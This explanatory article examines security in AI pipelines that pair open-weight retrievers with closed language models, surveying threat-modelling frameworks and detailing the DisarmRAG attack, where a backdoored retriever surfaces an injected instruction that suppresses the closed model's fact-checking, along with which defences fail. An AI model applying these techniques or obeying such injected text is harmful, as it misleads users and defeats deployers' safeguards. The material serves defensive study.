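# Security of AI pipelines that combine open-weight and closed models

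## Pipelines that combine open-weight and closed models

A compound AI system, or pipeline, is a product in which several models, data stores and software tools pass their outputs to one another. A shop's customer assistant, for example, may use one model to search the shop's documents and another to write the reply. Zaharia, Khattab and colleagues (2024) argued in *The shift from models to compound AI systems* that such systems, rather than single models, were producing more and more of the best results in AI. According to figures they cited from the data company Databricks, 60% of enterprise language-model applications used some form of document retrieval and 30% chained several steps.

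Many pipelines combine open-weight and closed models. The maker of an open-weight model publishes its weights, the numerical parameters learned in training, so anyone can download, run, inspect or alter the model. The maker of a closed model keeps the weights private, and everyone else uses the model through a service, usually an application programming interface (API). Security researchers say a person has white-box access if they can see a model's weights, and black-box access if they can only send inputs and read outputs. Everyone, including attackers, has white-box access to an open-weight model.

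If one component's output becomes another's input, the first is upstream of the second, and the second is downstream of the first. In a mixed pipeline, a closed model may be downstream of an open one that a stranger has altered or studied in full. The stranger cannot change the closed model's parameters, but may still influence its input and, through that, its behavior. Zaharia and colleagues noted that research had already shown that combined systems, such as a chatbot with a content filter, can have security risks that the individual models do not.

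### One question through a pipeline

One common design is retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), introduced in *Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Knowledge-Intensive NLP Tasks* (2020). A retriever selects documents, and a language model, called the generator, writes an answer from the question and the selected text. In the mixed version, the generator is a closed model and the retriever relies on an open-weight encoder, a model that turns a text or an image into a vector, which is a list of numbers that other components can use.

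Suppose a customer asks the shop's assistant, "Can I send back a laptop that has stopped working?" Before the question arrives, the shop has already run each of its documents through the encoder and stored the vectors in an index. *Efficient Passage Retrieval with Hashing for Open-domain Question Answering* (2021) describes this step for Dense Passage Retriever, a well-known early system. When the question comes in, the encoder turns it into a vector too. The retriever searches the index and returns the *k* documents with the highest scores, where *k* is fixed in advance by the shop. Ordinary software then pastes the text of those documents and the question into a template and sends the result to the closed model, which writes the reply.

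The score measures how closely two vectors agree. In the standard set-up, which *Scaling Laws For Dense Retrieval* (2024) sets out, the encoder maps questions and passages into one shared space, and the retriever scores each pair by inner product or by cosine similarity. For a question vector **q** and a document vector **d** with *n* numbers each, the inner product is

**q** · **d** = q₁d₁ + q₂d₂ + … + qₙdₙ

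Cosine similarity divides that sum by the lengths of the two vectors:

cos(**q**, **d**) = (**q** · **d**) / (‖**q**‖ ‖**d**‖)

Real vectors are long. The popular open encoder bge-m3, from the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence, produces 1,024 numbers per text in the experiments of *Probabilistic Relevance Decisions for Semantic Retrieval* (2026). Two numbers are enough to show the rule, though. Let the question have the made-up vector (0.8, 0.6), let *k* be 2, and let the shop have four documents:

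| Document | Vector | Inner product with the question | Rank |
|---|---|---|---|
| Returns policy | (0.6, 0.8) | 0.48 + 0.48 = 0.96 | 1 |
| Warranty terms | (1, 0) | 0.80 + 0 = 0.80 | 2 |
| Opening hours | (0, 1) | 0 + 0.60 = 0.60 | 3 |
| Canteen menu | (−0.6, 0.8) | −0.48 + 0.48 = 0 | 4 |

The retriever passes the returns policy and the warranty terms to the closed model, which does not receive the other two documents. All the vectors here have length 1, so inner product and cosine similarity give the same score. *M3-Embedding* (2024), which introduced bge-m3, also scales every vector to length 1. Without this scaling, the two scores can differ. If the vector for the opening hours were (0, 2), its inner product with the question vector would be 1.2, the highest of the four, but its cosine similarity would still be 0.6.

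The ranking depends entirely on where the encoder places each text. If it placed the same question at (0.28, 0.96), the opening hours would score 0.96 and the returns policy 0.94, while the warranty terms would fall to 0.28 and drop out of the prompt. The closed model would then answer without the warranty terms, and its input would not show the change, because in this simple design it receives only text, not vectors or scores.

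### Why builders mix components

Cost and privacy are developers' top reasons for choosing a model, according to Mozilla's July 2026 report on open-source AI. The price gap between open-weight and closed models is visible in traffic through Vercel's AI Gateway, a service that forwards developers' requests to many different models. *Open-Weight Models Are Gaining Ground in Enterprise AI* (Constellation Research, 2026) reports that open-weight models accounted for 29% of the gateway's tokens (the word fragments in which providers measure and bill text) in June 2026 but less than 4% of spending. Anthropic's closed models accounted for 32% of tokens and 61% of spending. This gap matters more for agents, which may make 20 or 50 model calls to finish a single job.

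The saving is sometimes smaller. *A SoK for SoCs* (2026), a study of AI tools for writing and sharing reports on cyberattacks, priced the same set of tests at about $84 on GPT-5.5, $207 on Claude Opus 4.8 and $75 on the open-weight GLM 5.2. Confidentiality was a stronger reason than cost to use an open-weight model there. One task was to remove sensitive details from an incident report before sharing it. An organisation that sends the raw report to an outside provider discloses the details it wants to protect, which it can avoid by running a model on its own hardware. In the study's survey of 18 practitioners, 13 named data privacy as a hurdle to using AI, and 6 named cost.

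GLM 5.2 matched the closed models at removing sensitive details, but when it listed the technical traces of an attack, about half were wrong. Results like these give a builder a reason to run one step on a local open model and another on a closed one. In a RAG pipeline, a local encoder lets a company index its whole archive without sending it anywhere. The privacy gain is only partial, because the closed generator still receives the documents retrieved for each question.

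Specialisation is another reason. Builders may want an encoder adapted to Korean or to legal documents, while leaving the hardest reasoning to a closed model. On Terminal-Bench 2.1, a demanding test of AI agents, GPT-5.5 scored 83.4% and the best open model in Mozilla's comparison scored 67.9% (Carey, 2026, *Mozilla Report*). Those figures date from July 2026, and both sides have released newer models since.

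It is harder to establish how many products chain the two kinds together. The best evidence comes from a May 2026 survey of 1,494 developers who were adding AI to their applications, described in SlashData's *Open models lead developer adoption at 79%*. In the survey, 50% used both open and closed models, 29% used only open ones and 21% used only closed ones. But the 50% would include any developer who used an open model in one product and a closed model in another. Many of these projects were also unfinished. Of the developers using open models, 51% ran them in production, compared with 63% of those using closed models.

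Other evidence on adoption is mixed. On Vercel's gateway, the open-weight share of tokens rose from about 11% in April 2026 to 62% on August 22, and teams with more than 10 million requests a month regularly used 35 models on average. Constellation Research cautions against treating this one gateway as representative of the whole market. In August, Kulp (2026) reported in *Companies kick the tires on open-weight models amid AI cost crunches* that open-weight models were still far from the norm in large companies, though several executives were testing whether to route some of their prompts to them.

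### How widely developers reuse open components

Gateway traffic is a poor measure of encoder use because companies can run encoders on their own machines. Downloads from Hugging Face, the main public site for sharing models, are a better measure. In *DisarmRAG*, a study of attacks through a tampered retriever, Dai, Ji and colleagues (2026) report that text encoders account for over 45% of all model downloads on the site. For the encoder bge-m3 alone, they counted over 355 fine-tunes, which are copies trained further, and 67 quantised versions, which store the parameters less precisely so that the model runs on cheaper hardware. Another encoder family, multilingual-e5-large, had at least 161 third-party variants.

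Among these variants, a Korean version of bge-m3 had more than 85,000 downloads and a quantised version more than 12,000. Download counts are an imprecise measure of deployment, because a downloaded model may never be deployed and one automated build can fetch the same file many times. Each variant is a separate checkpoint (a saved file of parameters), and the person who deploys it often knows little about the person who made it.

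Developers reuse much more than text encoders. Constellation Research cites a Hugging Face count of more than 151,000 models derived from Qwen, a Chinese family of open-weight models. Developers also build parts of earlier models into new ones. For example, the image generator Stable Diffusion processes its text input with the encoder from CLIP, an earlier model (Hintersdorf, Struppek and Kersting, *Balancing Transparency and Risk*, 2023). What an attacker learns about one popular encoder may therefore apply to many products.

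### Why openness alone does not settle the risk

Microsoft and NVIDIA say in joint guidance on open-weight models that risk depends on the model, its use and the safeguards around it, so the open component is not always the weak one (Markovic, *With open-weight AI, more of the security burden falls on enterprises*, 2026).

Public weights help defenders as well as attackers. The UK government's AI Security Institute says open-weight models are more transparent and allow widespread red teaming, in which testers deliberately try to make a model fail. An industry letter that Microsoft published in July 2026 argues that closed models can also suffer breaches, or fail in ways that outsiders cannot detect. Its signatories have a commercial interest, but they are right that a deployer cannot inspect the inside of a closed model for faults. However, the institute also warns that people can remove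 an open-weight model's safeguards quickly and cheaply. Nothing then stops them from sharing the altered copy.

For the deployer, the practical difference between closed and open-weight models is who supplies the controls. Markovic writes that closed models frequently come with guardrails and security monitoring from the provider, whereas open-weight models often arrive as files without them. A company that runs such a file has to add its own checks. *Unlocking the Weights* (2026), a guide from the law firm Cooley, warns that a company hosting its own model may also have no provider contractually bound to cover its losses if the output causes harm. Renting an open-weight model from a hosting firm removes some of the operational work, but the deployer still has to find out which safeguards the firm runs.

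In a mixed pipeline, the closed provider's guardrails cover its own model but not an open-weight encoder running on the deployer's server. The connection between the two is a trust boundary, a point where data passes between components under different control and should be checked or restricted.

### Three positions an attacker can hold

The attackers considered here target the people who run or use a pipeline. They can supply a tampered checkpoint, read public weights or control a component in a running system. *Adversaries Can Misuse Combinations of Safe Models* (Jones, Dragan and Steinhardt, 2024) covers a different problem, in which the user is the attacker and combines an open model with a closed one to complete a harmful task.

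An attacker can alter an open model and publish the tampered checkpoint. This involves no break-in, so the attack fails if nobody installs the checkpoint. The alteration may be a backdoor, which is hidden behaviour that appears only when a certain input, called the trigger, is present. Hintersdorf and colleagues explain that users have trouble noticing a backdoor because the model works as expected on all other inputs. Dai and colleagues assume an attacker of this type who has full control of the retriever's encoder before deployment and can publish new documents that the victim may later add to the knowledge base. This attacker cannot query the victim's language model, see its instructions or freely change the documents already in the knowledge base.

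An attacker can exploit public weights without changing the victim's software. The attacker downloads an open model, uses white-box access to prepare a document or image on their own computer, and then places that input where the victim's system will process it. If the target pipeline contains the same open model, the attacker can test the input on an exact copy beforehand. If the target is a different, closed model, the open model serves as a surrogate, and the input may not work on the target. Hintersdorf and colleagues described this use of public weights in 2023, adding that attacks are possible to some extent without them but are more difficult. Verifying that the victim's copy of the model is genuine does not prevent this attack, because the attacker has not tampered with it.

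In the remaining position, the attacker controls one component while the system runs. The attacker may have broken into the server that hosts a helper model, or may operate an outside agent that the pipeline consults. Unlike the publisher of a tampered file, this attacker can read live requests and adjust each output in response. One method is prompt injection, in which the attacker supplies text that the receiving model should treat as data but obeys as an instruction. An uncompromised retriever can also return a document containing such text, so prompt injection does not by itself show which position the attacker holds. Dai and colleagues explicitly exclude a breach of the running system from their threat model, so their results do not measure what such an attacker could do.

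Experiments on all of these positions commonly report an attack success rate, the share of attempts that reach the attacker's goal. Studies can define that goal differently, for example as a wrong answer to a chosen question or as a leaked document, so a higher rate in one study does not show that its attack is more dangerous.

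## How attackers on such pipelines are modelled

A threat model specifies the assets a system's owner wants to protect, the attacker's goals, the access and knowledge the attacker starts with, and the attacks that are out of scope. Researchers who assume different threat models can reach opposite conclusions about the same pipeline, so an attack success rate means little without the threat model it was measured under.

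The assets in a compound AI system belong to several parties. *SoK* (Banerjee, Sahu and colleagues, 2024), a survey of attacks on such systems, sorts the assets into four groups: the data that trained the models, the models themselves, the knowledge database, and the inference data, which is whatever users send in. In the shop's assistant, the documents belong to the shop, the question to the customer and the closed model's parameters to its maker. The open encoder's parameters are not secret, but the shop still needs them to be unaltered.

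The survey also lists the parties that an analyst must class as trusted or untrusted, including the hardware manufacturer, the owner of the computing platform, the model owners and the developers of third-party software. For example, a shop might reasonably trust its cloud provider but not the stranger who published the encoder it uses.

Access, meaning what an attacker can query, read or change, is easily confused with knowledge, meaning what the attacker has learned about the system. Someone who has downloaded the encoder that the shop uses may know all its parameters but be unable to change them on the shop's server, and may know almost nothing about the closed model. A single label such as "white-box attacker" does not capture these differences, so it helps to grade knowledge separately for each component, as researchers have done for malware detectors.

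Dai and colleagues leave a breach of the running system out of their retriever study, but that omission is not evidence that such a breach is unlikely.

### Failures between components

A builder could test an encoder and a closed model separately and find nothing wrong with either. In the broken laptop example, a different vector for the same question was enough to drop the warranty terms from the prompt. In separate tests, the closed model would answer accurately from the text it received, and the encoder might produce good rankings for nearly every question. The customer would still get an incomplete answer, and the builder would find the cause only by following that question through the whole pipeline.

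Privacy can fail in the same way. Banerjee and colleagues cite earlier research in which models designed to protect privacy leaked data once they ran alongside other software.

Sinha, Grimes and colleagues (2025), in *From Firewalls to Frontiers*, argue that red teams are poorly organised to find such failures. They draw on a review of 99 papers about red-teaming AI and 69 about conventional cyber red-teaming. All of the AI papers described a team exploiting an AI component, but none reported scanning a system for weaknesses or exploiting its ordinary software. None of the cyber papers described exploiting an AI component. Published papers are an imperfect guide to practice, since commercial testers may do both kinds of work without writing about it.

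Sinha and colleagues argue that attackers take the easiest way in, whether through a model or the software around it. They are responding to researchers who hold that AI differs so much from ordinary software that it needs its own testers and its own procedures for disclosing flaws. Sinha and colleagues add that a builder can make a secure system out of insecure components, given the right controls. Testing a model on its own may therefore overstate or understate the danger it poses in a pipeline, depending on how well the pipeline is designed.

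### The Cascade framework

In March 2026 an overlapping group of researchers published a method for red-teaming whole pipelines. Banerjee, Sahu and colleagues (2026), in *Cascade*, start from a description of the pipeline, the attacker's goal and the attacker's capability. They express the goal as a violation of one of five security properties:

| Property | What it requires | Example of a violation |
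|---|---|---|
| Confidentiality | No component leaks what its owner wants to keep secret | A restricted entry in a document index reaches an outsider |
| Integrity | Nobody alters a component or the connections between components | Someone changes a model's parameters or plants a false document |
| Safety | The pipeline does not produce harmful or incorrect content | A coding assistant writes vulnerable code |
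| Availability | Nobody interferes with the pipeline's operation | A component crashes, or someone swaps a model for a worse one |
| Authorization | Nobody gains access beyond their permissions | An outsider gets into the document database |

Two of these definitions are broader than they may sound. Integrity covers the connections as well as the components, so an analyst using the framework has a reason to examine what passes between two models. Safety covers wrong answers as well as harmful ones. The properties also overlap. A false document planted in the knowledge base breaches integrity immediately, and also breaches safety when the generator repeats it to a customer.

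The framework has three levels of attacker. A remote attacker can send queries or add files through the pipeline's normal interface, but cannot see the individual components or how they connect. A privileged attacker controls some part of the pipeline, such as a model's training data, the entries in a vector database, the software that schedules each step, or the set of tools an agent can call. A hardware attacker can measure or disturb the machines the pipeline runs on. These levels describe where an attacker starts, since a remote attacker who finds a suitable software flaw can become a privileged one.

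An attacker who controls one open component counts as privileged. Banerjee and colleagues explicitly include people who insert backdoors into models, and note that a privileged attacker can violate several of the properties without controlling every component.

The privileged level is coarse. It includes both an administrator who can watch live requests and a stranger who uploaded a tampered checkpoint months ago and has had no contact with the victim since. White-box access to a model also counts as privileged, which makes sense for a closed model but less so for an open-weight one, where everyone has it. Someone who only studies public weights may have no more access to the running pipeline than an ordinary customer. An analyst of a mixed pipeline therefore needs to record the attacker's access to each component as well as the overall level.

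To find possible attacks, the researchers compiled a catalogue of 100 papers from the previous five years on attacks against models, 100 software flaws from the public Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures (CVE) database, and a collection of hardware attacks. Each entry is labelled with the property it violates. The framework shortlists the entries that fit the attacker's goal and capability, then tests whether one of them, or a combination, works against the pipeline.

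Interest in combinations comes from a weakness in many published attacks, which assume direct contact with a single model. If another model paraphrases each question first, an attack that depends on exact wording may fail. So testing a model alone can overstate a danger as well as miss one. Safeguards also depend on the system around them. The researchers point out that guardrails (models that screen inputs or outputs for unsafe content) often rest on the assumption that the flow of data between components is intact.

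In demonstrations, Banerjee and colleagues defeated a pipeline's protections by combining software and hardware faults with known attacks on models. But the models they name in their main test are open Llama models, and they calculated the overall success rates partly from other papers' figures, so their framework is more useful here as a vocabulary for describing attacks than as evidence of how often closed models fail.

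Much of that vocabulary comes from the 2024 survey, which shares four authors with Cascade. The survey had four levels of attacker because it separated attackers who can run commands that observe the hardware from those who can physically touch it. It used only the three traditional properties of computer security: confidentiality, integrity and availability. Safety and authorization are additions, and safety makes it much easier to describe a pipeline that runs normally, leaks nothing and gives a wrong answer.

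The survey also organized its attacks using MITRE ATT&CK, a knowledge base of how real attackers behave on computer systems, from first reconnaissance to final damage. Security teams already use ATT&CK and several similar catalogues, and most teams will encounter these before Cascade.

### Catalogues that practitioners use

STRIDE is the oldest of the common methods. Microsoft engineers devised it in 1999, and the name stands for six kinds of threat: spoofing (posing as someone else), tampering, repudiation (denying an action one took), information disclosure, denial of service and elevation of privilege. An analyst draws a diagram of how data moves through a system, marks the trust boundaries and considers the six threats at each component and connection. This is useful for pipelines because it directs the analyst's attention to the links between models.

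But none of the six categories is specific to learned behavior. If someone alters a retriever before publishing it, the installed retriever still sends passages unaltered from the correct server over a protected connection. The analyst would find no spoofing or tampering on that link, even though the attacker may have influenced which passages the retriever selects. The tampering happened earlier, to the model file, and the analyst will catch it only if the diagram includes the site from which the company downloaded the file.

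MITRE, an American non-profit research organisation, maintains a counterpart to ATT&CK for AI systems. The July 2026 release of MITRE's *ATLAS* (2026) has 16 tactics, which are the aims an attacker pursues at different stages, and lists techniques for achieving them. All the attacker positions in a mixed pipeline have a counterpart there:

- For tampered checkpoints, ATLAS has entries on compromised models in the supply chain and on manipulated models, including those with backdoors.
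- For public weights, an entry on acquiring public models covers their use in tailoring attacks.
- For a component under an attacker's control at run time, one entry covers agent tools that return poisoned responses. A tactic called lateral movement covers an attacker's progress from one part of an AI system to others, such as a vector database or an agent.

ATLAS also grades each technique as feasible, demonstrated or realized. The July release grades malware hidden in model files as realized, but the poisoning of a model's weights only as demonstrated. This suggests that known incidents have involved malicious code more than altered weights, although most research on backdoored components concerns altered weights. On July 31, MITRE added another entry for changes to the prompt templates and settings packaged with a model, so a downloaded model can be unsafe even if its weights are genuine.

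Cunningham and Dotter (2026), in *MITRE ATLAS Grows through Collaboration with CTID and Industry*, report that ATLAS has moved to monthly releases and that one recent project helped to add or update more than 45 techniques. A company that bases its threat model on ATLAS should therefore note which release it used. ATLAS sorts attacks by what the attacker does, so the company also has to work out which links in its own pipeline each technique could affect.

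The best-known lists come from OWASP, a non-profit foundation for software security. OWASP (2026) published the current edition of its Top 10 for LLM (large language model) Applications on August 3. Prompt injection ranks first, followed by sensitive information disclosure and excessive agency, according to SC Media's *OWASP updates top 10 security risks for LLM applications*. Excessive agency means a model has more tools, permissions or autonomy than its job requires.

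The OWASP ranking is mostly expert opinion. A community vote supplied three-quarters of the weight and recorded incidents supplied the rest, according to Invicti's *OWASP LLM Top 10 2026* (2026). Of the 7,714 incidents, 6,639 had enough detail to classify. Infosecurity Magazine's *Prompt Injection Remains Biggest LLM Risk, Despite Limited Incidents* reports that prompt injection would not have made the top ten on incident numbers alone. OWASP says companies work hard to prevent it, so fewer successful attacks reach public databases. That is plausible, but the numbers would look the same if the attack were rarer than experts believe. The ranking can therefore help readers decide which risks to examine, but it doesn't measure how often they occur.

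The main difficulty in applying OWASP's list to links between models is that it divides risks by type. A tampered retriever is both a supply chain risk, in fourth place, and a case of data and model poisoning, in fifth. If it retrieves a document containing hidden instructions, the result is prompt injection. Vector and embedding weaknesses have a separate entry, in ninth place, whose scope Invicti describes as unchanged since the previous edition. In that edition's entry, *LLM08:2025 Vector and Embedding Weaknesses*, OWASP warned about poisoned data and recommended strict access controls on the vector store. Those controls are sensible, but they do not establish whether the encoder that produced the vectors is trustworthy. A team that assigns each entry to a different person could easily check all of them without anyone following a document from the store to the final answer.

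In December 2025, OWASP introduced a second list, for agents, in *OWASP Top 10 for Agentic Applications* (Sotiropoulos, Katz and Del Rosario, 2025). According to the 2026 edition of the LLM list, that list covers models that serve as components of an application, while the agent list covers models that act, with their own tools and memory. Many mixed pipelines fall under both lists. Invicti reports that the people who wrote the LLM list say neither list is complete without the other.

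The agent list covers links more directly. Its supply chain entry includes compromised tools, prompts, plugins and agents, according to TechRepublic's *OWASP Drops First AI Agent Risk List*. Microsoft summarises two more entries. Insecure inter-agent communication lets an attacker fake, intercept or alter messages because authentication or integrity checks are weak. Cascading failures occur when one fault spreads through agents, tools and workflows until it affects the whole system.

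Authentication establishes who sent a message and whether it arrived unchanged. An agent under an attacker's control could pass every such check and still send harmful content. The entry on cascading failures describes how bad outputs spread, but a company still has to trace their route through its own product.

### A company document assistant, link by link

Suppose a company gives its staff an assistant that answers questions about internal documents and can send emails. An open-weight retriever on the company's own server searches the document store. A closed model reads the selected passages and writes the answer. If an employee asks the assistant to send an email, the closed model sends a request to an email tool, which delivers the message.

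The company wants to protect its documents, the accuracy of the answers and the use of its email account. Its threat model covers outsiders, suppliers and staff who exceed their permissions. It leaves out hardware attacks and a breach at the closed model's provider. The table lists each link and what the design assumes at the receiving end.

| Link | Who controls the sender | What the sender emits | What the receiver assumes | Main properties at stake |
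|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model publisher to company server | An outside person or organisation | The retriever's model file | The file is the model that its description promises, with no hidden changes | Integrity |
| Employee to retriever | The employee, or anyone using the employee's account | A question | The person asking may search these documents | Authorization |
| Document store to retriever | The company, and everyone who can add or edit a document | Document text | The text is genuine and its access labels are correct | Integrity, authorization |
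| Retriever to closed model | The company runs it, but the publisher set its parameters | Selected passages | The passages are relevant, the employee may read them, and they contain information and not commands | Integrity, confidentiality |
| Closed model to employee | The provider controls the model, and the company writes its instructions | An answer | The answer reflects the company's documents | Safety |
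| Closed model to email tool | The same two parties | A recipient, a subject and a message | The employee wanted this message to go to this recipient | Confidentiality, authorization |

Availability is at risk on every link, so the table has no separate row for it. For example, if the retriever stops returning passages, the closed model may answer from its training alone, and employees may not notice.

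The link from the retriever to the closed model deserves the most care. The retriever's publisher set the parameters that determine which passages it selects, but an ordinary inventory would list it as internal and trusted because the company owns the server, holds the passwords and can switch the retriever off. As in the shop's assistant, the closed model cannot detect whether it should have received different passages. The passages also leave the company, which puts their confidentiality at risk.

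Several kinds of attacker could affect this link. In Cascade's terms, the publisher of a tampered retriever and anyone with administrator rights over the document store are privileged attackers. A supplier whose files enter the store by the normal route is closer to a remote attacker, since the supplier can add material but cannot see or change anything else. The company needs evidence of where the model file came from, who holds administrator rights, and which outside documents enter the store.

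The rows also depend on one another. A false document violates integrity when it enters the store, but the first visible sign may be a wrong answer to an employee several steps later. If the closed model treats text in a passage as a command, the assumption at the email tool may also fail, because the request it receives may not be what the employee wanted. The tool could work as intended and still send a confidential document to the wrong person, so someone who investigated only the tool would find no fault in it.

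Some parts of this table match the catalogues better than others. The model file corresponds to the supply chain entries in ATLAS and both OWASP lists, and the email tool corresponds to excessive agency. The link from the retriever to the closed model has no single entry in the OWASP lists. It could come under prompt injection, poisoning or vector weaknesses, depending on what went wrong upstream.

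Infosecurity Magazine reports that OWASP's advice on prompt injection is to assume that a model will eventually follow instructions it should have ignored, and to limit what its outputs can reach. In this example, the company could restrict the email tool to writing only to the employee who asked. The tool could then no longer send documents to an outsider, whichever component caused the bad request. The restriction would not determine whether that employee was allowed to read the passages, which depends on the access labels in the document store.

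## A tampered retriever feeding a closed language model

In the company's document assistant, the passages that the open-weight retriever sends to the closed model deserved the most care. Dai and colleagues published DisarmRAG, an attack on that link, at CCS, a major computer security conference, in November 2026.

Most earlier attacks on RAG planted false documents in the knowledge base and left the retriever unchanged. The attacker hoped that the retriever would select these documents and the language model would repeat them, a method called corpus poisoning. Dai and colleagues reran five such attacks on Natural Questions, a collection of real Google searches. They varied the system prompt, which contains the developer's standing instructions to the model. The attacks succeeded 82.3% of the time on average when the prompt asked only for a short answer, but 22.3% when it included common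 instructions to check the retrieved text and use real-world knowledge. The researchers attribute the drop to self-correction, in which the model compares the retrieved text with what it learned in training and rejects claims that conflict.

Average attack success fell from 74% to 23% across all five attacks and the five models in the full results, and from 82% to 26% for the three strongest attacks. The starting prompt asked for brevity, which favors the attacker because it discourages the model from correcting anything. With no extra instruction, the average over the five attacks was 56%. About a third of the fall therefore came from dropping the request for brevity, and the rest came from adding the checks, which is still a large benefit from a sentence or two of prompt.

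Self-correction is limited by what the model already knows. Natural Questions covers public facts, many of which a model has learned in training. But a closed model has probably never seen the shop's warranty terms, so it would have little to compare a false version with.

### What the attacker controls

The attacker in DisarmRAG picks a question and a wrong answer in advance. They publish a tampered retriever as a drop-in replacement for the original, perhaps advertising it as better for a particular language or field. They can also contribute documents to the knowledge base, but cannot read those already there, query the closed model, see its system prompt or break into the victim's servers.

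To target different questions later, the attacker has to upload a new version of the retriever and wait for the victim to install it. The planted text also has to work against a system prompt the attacker has never read.

### Why control of the ranking matters

To suppress self-correction, the attacker must get an instruction that discourages checking into the closed model's input. This is a prompt injection, and the hard part is getting it retrieved. An instruction about how to answer has nothing to do with laptops or returns, so an untampered retriever would rank it far below documents about those topics.

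In the shop's example, the customer's question had the vector (0.8, 0.6). The retriever passed on the top two documents, the returns policy and the warranty terms, and the canteen menu came last with a score of 0. An unrelated instruction would normally score about as low. But if a tampered encoder gives the instruction the same vector as the question, its score becomes 0.64 + 0.36 = 1.00, which beats the returns policy at 0.96. The retriever then passes on the instruction and the returns policy, and leaves out the warranty terms. As before, nothing in the closed model's input shows that the ranking was wrong.

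Attackers have also tried to get the same effect by rewriting the planted text and leaving the retriever untouched. Dai and colleagues tested three such methods. Two got the instruction retrieved for only 34% and 15% of questions. The third succeeded every time, but its text was close to gibberish. Its perplexity, a measure of how poorly a language model predicts a text, was 2,818, compared with 35 for normal text. An attacker who controls the retriever can write the instruction in fluent English and still have it retrieved.

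The attacker also plants several false passages that support the wrong answer, because the instruction alone does not supply it. In the main experiments the retriever returned five texts, and the ideal result for the attacker was one instruction and four false passages. With no genuine document among the five, the closed model could check the false passages only against its own knowledge, which it would have been instructed not to use.

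### What the experiments measured

Dai and colleagues tested two closed language models, OpenAI's GPT-4o mini and Alibaba's Qwen2.5-Max. They also tested four models with published weights: DeepSeek-V3, DeepSeek-R1, QwQ and GPT-OSS-120B. They sampled 100 questions each from Natural Questions, HotpotQA (whose questions require facts from more than one document) and MS MARCO (built from web searches).

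They counted an attack as successful only if the response contained the attacker's answer and left out the correct one. This is stricter than the usual test, which requires only the attacker's answer and so counts a response that mentions the false claim in order to reject it. They used the most effective defensive system prompt they had found.

These are the results for the closed models with Contriever, the main retriever in the study:

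| Question set | Closed model | DisarmRAG | Best earlier attack tested |
|---|---|---|---|
| Natural Questions | GPT-4o mini | 94% | 48% |
| Natural Questions | Qwen2.5-Max | 80% | 32% |
| HotpotQA | GPT-4o mini | 84% | 59% |
| HotpotQA | Qwen2.5-Max | 89% | 56% |
| MS MARCO | GPT-4o mini | 87% | 43% |
| MS MARCO | Qwen2.5-Max | 73% | 38% |

The attack's best-known result, a 94% success rate against GPT-4o mini, is 46 percentage points above the best earlier method. The gap ranges from 25 to 48 points across the table. Models that reason at length before answering were no better at resisting the attack. On Natural Questions, it succeeded 95% of the time against DeepSeek-R1 and 93% against QwQ.

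Changing the defensive prompt made little difference. Across five such prompts, the attack succeeded 90% to 93% of the time on GPT-4o mini and 79% to 88% on Qwen2.5-Max, so the researchers' summary figure of over 90% does not hold for every model. They also tried instructions they had not used in preparing the attack. One told the model to treat retrieved text as reference material and ignore any instructions inside it. With that instruction alone, the attack still succeeded 93% of the time on GPT-4o mini and 94% on Qwen2.5-Max. Builders therefore can't rely on such an instruction to separate data from commands, at least with these models.

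The main figures overstate how well the attack would work in practice, because the researchers edited the retriever afresh for each question. The 94% is the success rate across a hundred different retrievers, each with one target question. A real attacker would publish one file and probably want it to cover many questions. When a single file targeted 25 questions at once, the success rate was 78% on Natural Questions and HotpotQA and 83% on MS MARCO.

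Retrieving more documents also helped the defender somewhat. When the retriever returned twice as many documents as there were planted false passages, the attack's success rate fell to 60% on Qwen2.5-Max but stayed above 70% on GPT-4o mini.

### Whether the tampering shows

A builder would normally evaluate a new retriever on a standard benchmark. Dai and colleagues used BEIR, a collection of retrieval tasks, and report that editing Contriever for one question changed its performance by less than 1%. This is roughly right, but some drops were larger. On Natural Questions, the share of relevant documents that the retriever found in its top 100 fell by 1.1 percentage points. On FEVER, a set of factual claims to verify, one measure of ranking quality fell by 2 points.

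The changes were larger in other conditions. A single edit to GTE, another open retriever, reduced the share of relevant documents it found on Natural Questions by 3.5 points. Putting 25 target questions into one Contriever file reduced a ranking measure on HotpotQA by just over 5 points.

Anyone who compares a variant's scores with the original's can see drops of that size. But many third-party variants are supposed to differ from the original. If a company downloads a version adapted to Korean or legal texts, slightly lower scores on general English questions would look like a normal effect of specialization.

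### How the defences fared

Dai and colleagues then added defences to the pipeline. The table gives attack success on Natural Questions, except for TrustRAG, whose figures are averages over the three question sets.

| Defence | What it does | Attack success |
|---|---|---|
| None beyond the prompt | The model checks retrieved text against its own knowledge | 94% |
| Ensemble retrieval | Combines the retriever's score with a score for matching words | 90% |
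| Anomaly detection | Removes retrieved texts with unusual language | 89% |
| Self-RAG | The model critiques the retrieved text and its own answer | 87% |
| Paraphrasing | Rewords the question before retrieval | 83% |
| InstructRAG | The model explains how the documents support its answer | 79% |
| TrustRAG | Groups the retrieved texts and filters out suspicious ones | 22%, then 72% after the attacker adapted |

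Ensemble retrieval sounds as if it should work well, because the word-matching method, BM25, has no learned parameters for an attacker to edit. Its weakness here was the weighting. The combined score was

score = 0.3 × word match + 0.7 × vector match

with both parts scaled to a common range. Take that range as 0 to 1. A planted instruction that shares no words with the question but has a perfect vector match scores 0.70. A genuine passage with a word match of 0.6 and a vector match of 0.7 scores 0.18 + 0.49 = 0.67 and ranks below it. The tampered component supplied most of the score, so it could outvote the honest one. A different weighting might protect better, at some cost to ordinary searches, but the researchers report only this one.

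Anomaly detection flags strange text, so it failed against the DisarmRAG instruction, which had a perplexity of 36, almost the same as normal text. The same filter cut two of the rewriting methods, which produced stranger text, to 43% and 34%. *A Survey of Secure Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (Xu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 135 works and found that many defences assume malicious text is abnormal or easy to separate from the rest, while recent attacks plant fluent text that fits the collection.

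TrustRAG was the only defence in the study that stopped the original attack most of the time. The attack's success rate rose from 22% to 72% when the researchers changed the planted instruction to get past TrustRAG. The study's threat model assumes the attacker doesn't know which defences the victim runs, so the 22% figure is relevant too. But relying on it would be unwise, because attackers can also read about TrustRAG.

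Another option is a reranker, a model that rescores the retrieved texts before the generator reads them. Dai and colleagues accept that this could help if the reranker comes from a trusted source, but it is often another downloaded model. In a small test on 50 questions, editing a reranker raised its average relevance score for the planted instruction from 0.000 to 0.999 out of 1. A reranker from an unverified source would therefore give the builder a second supply chain to secure.

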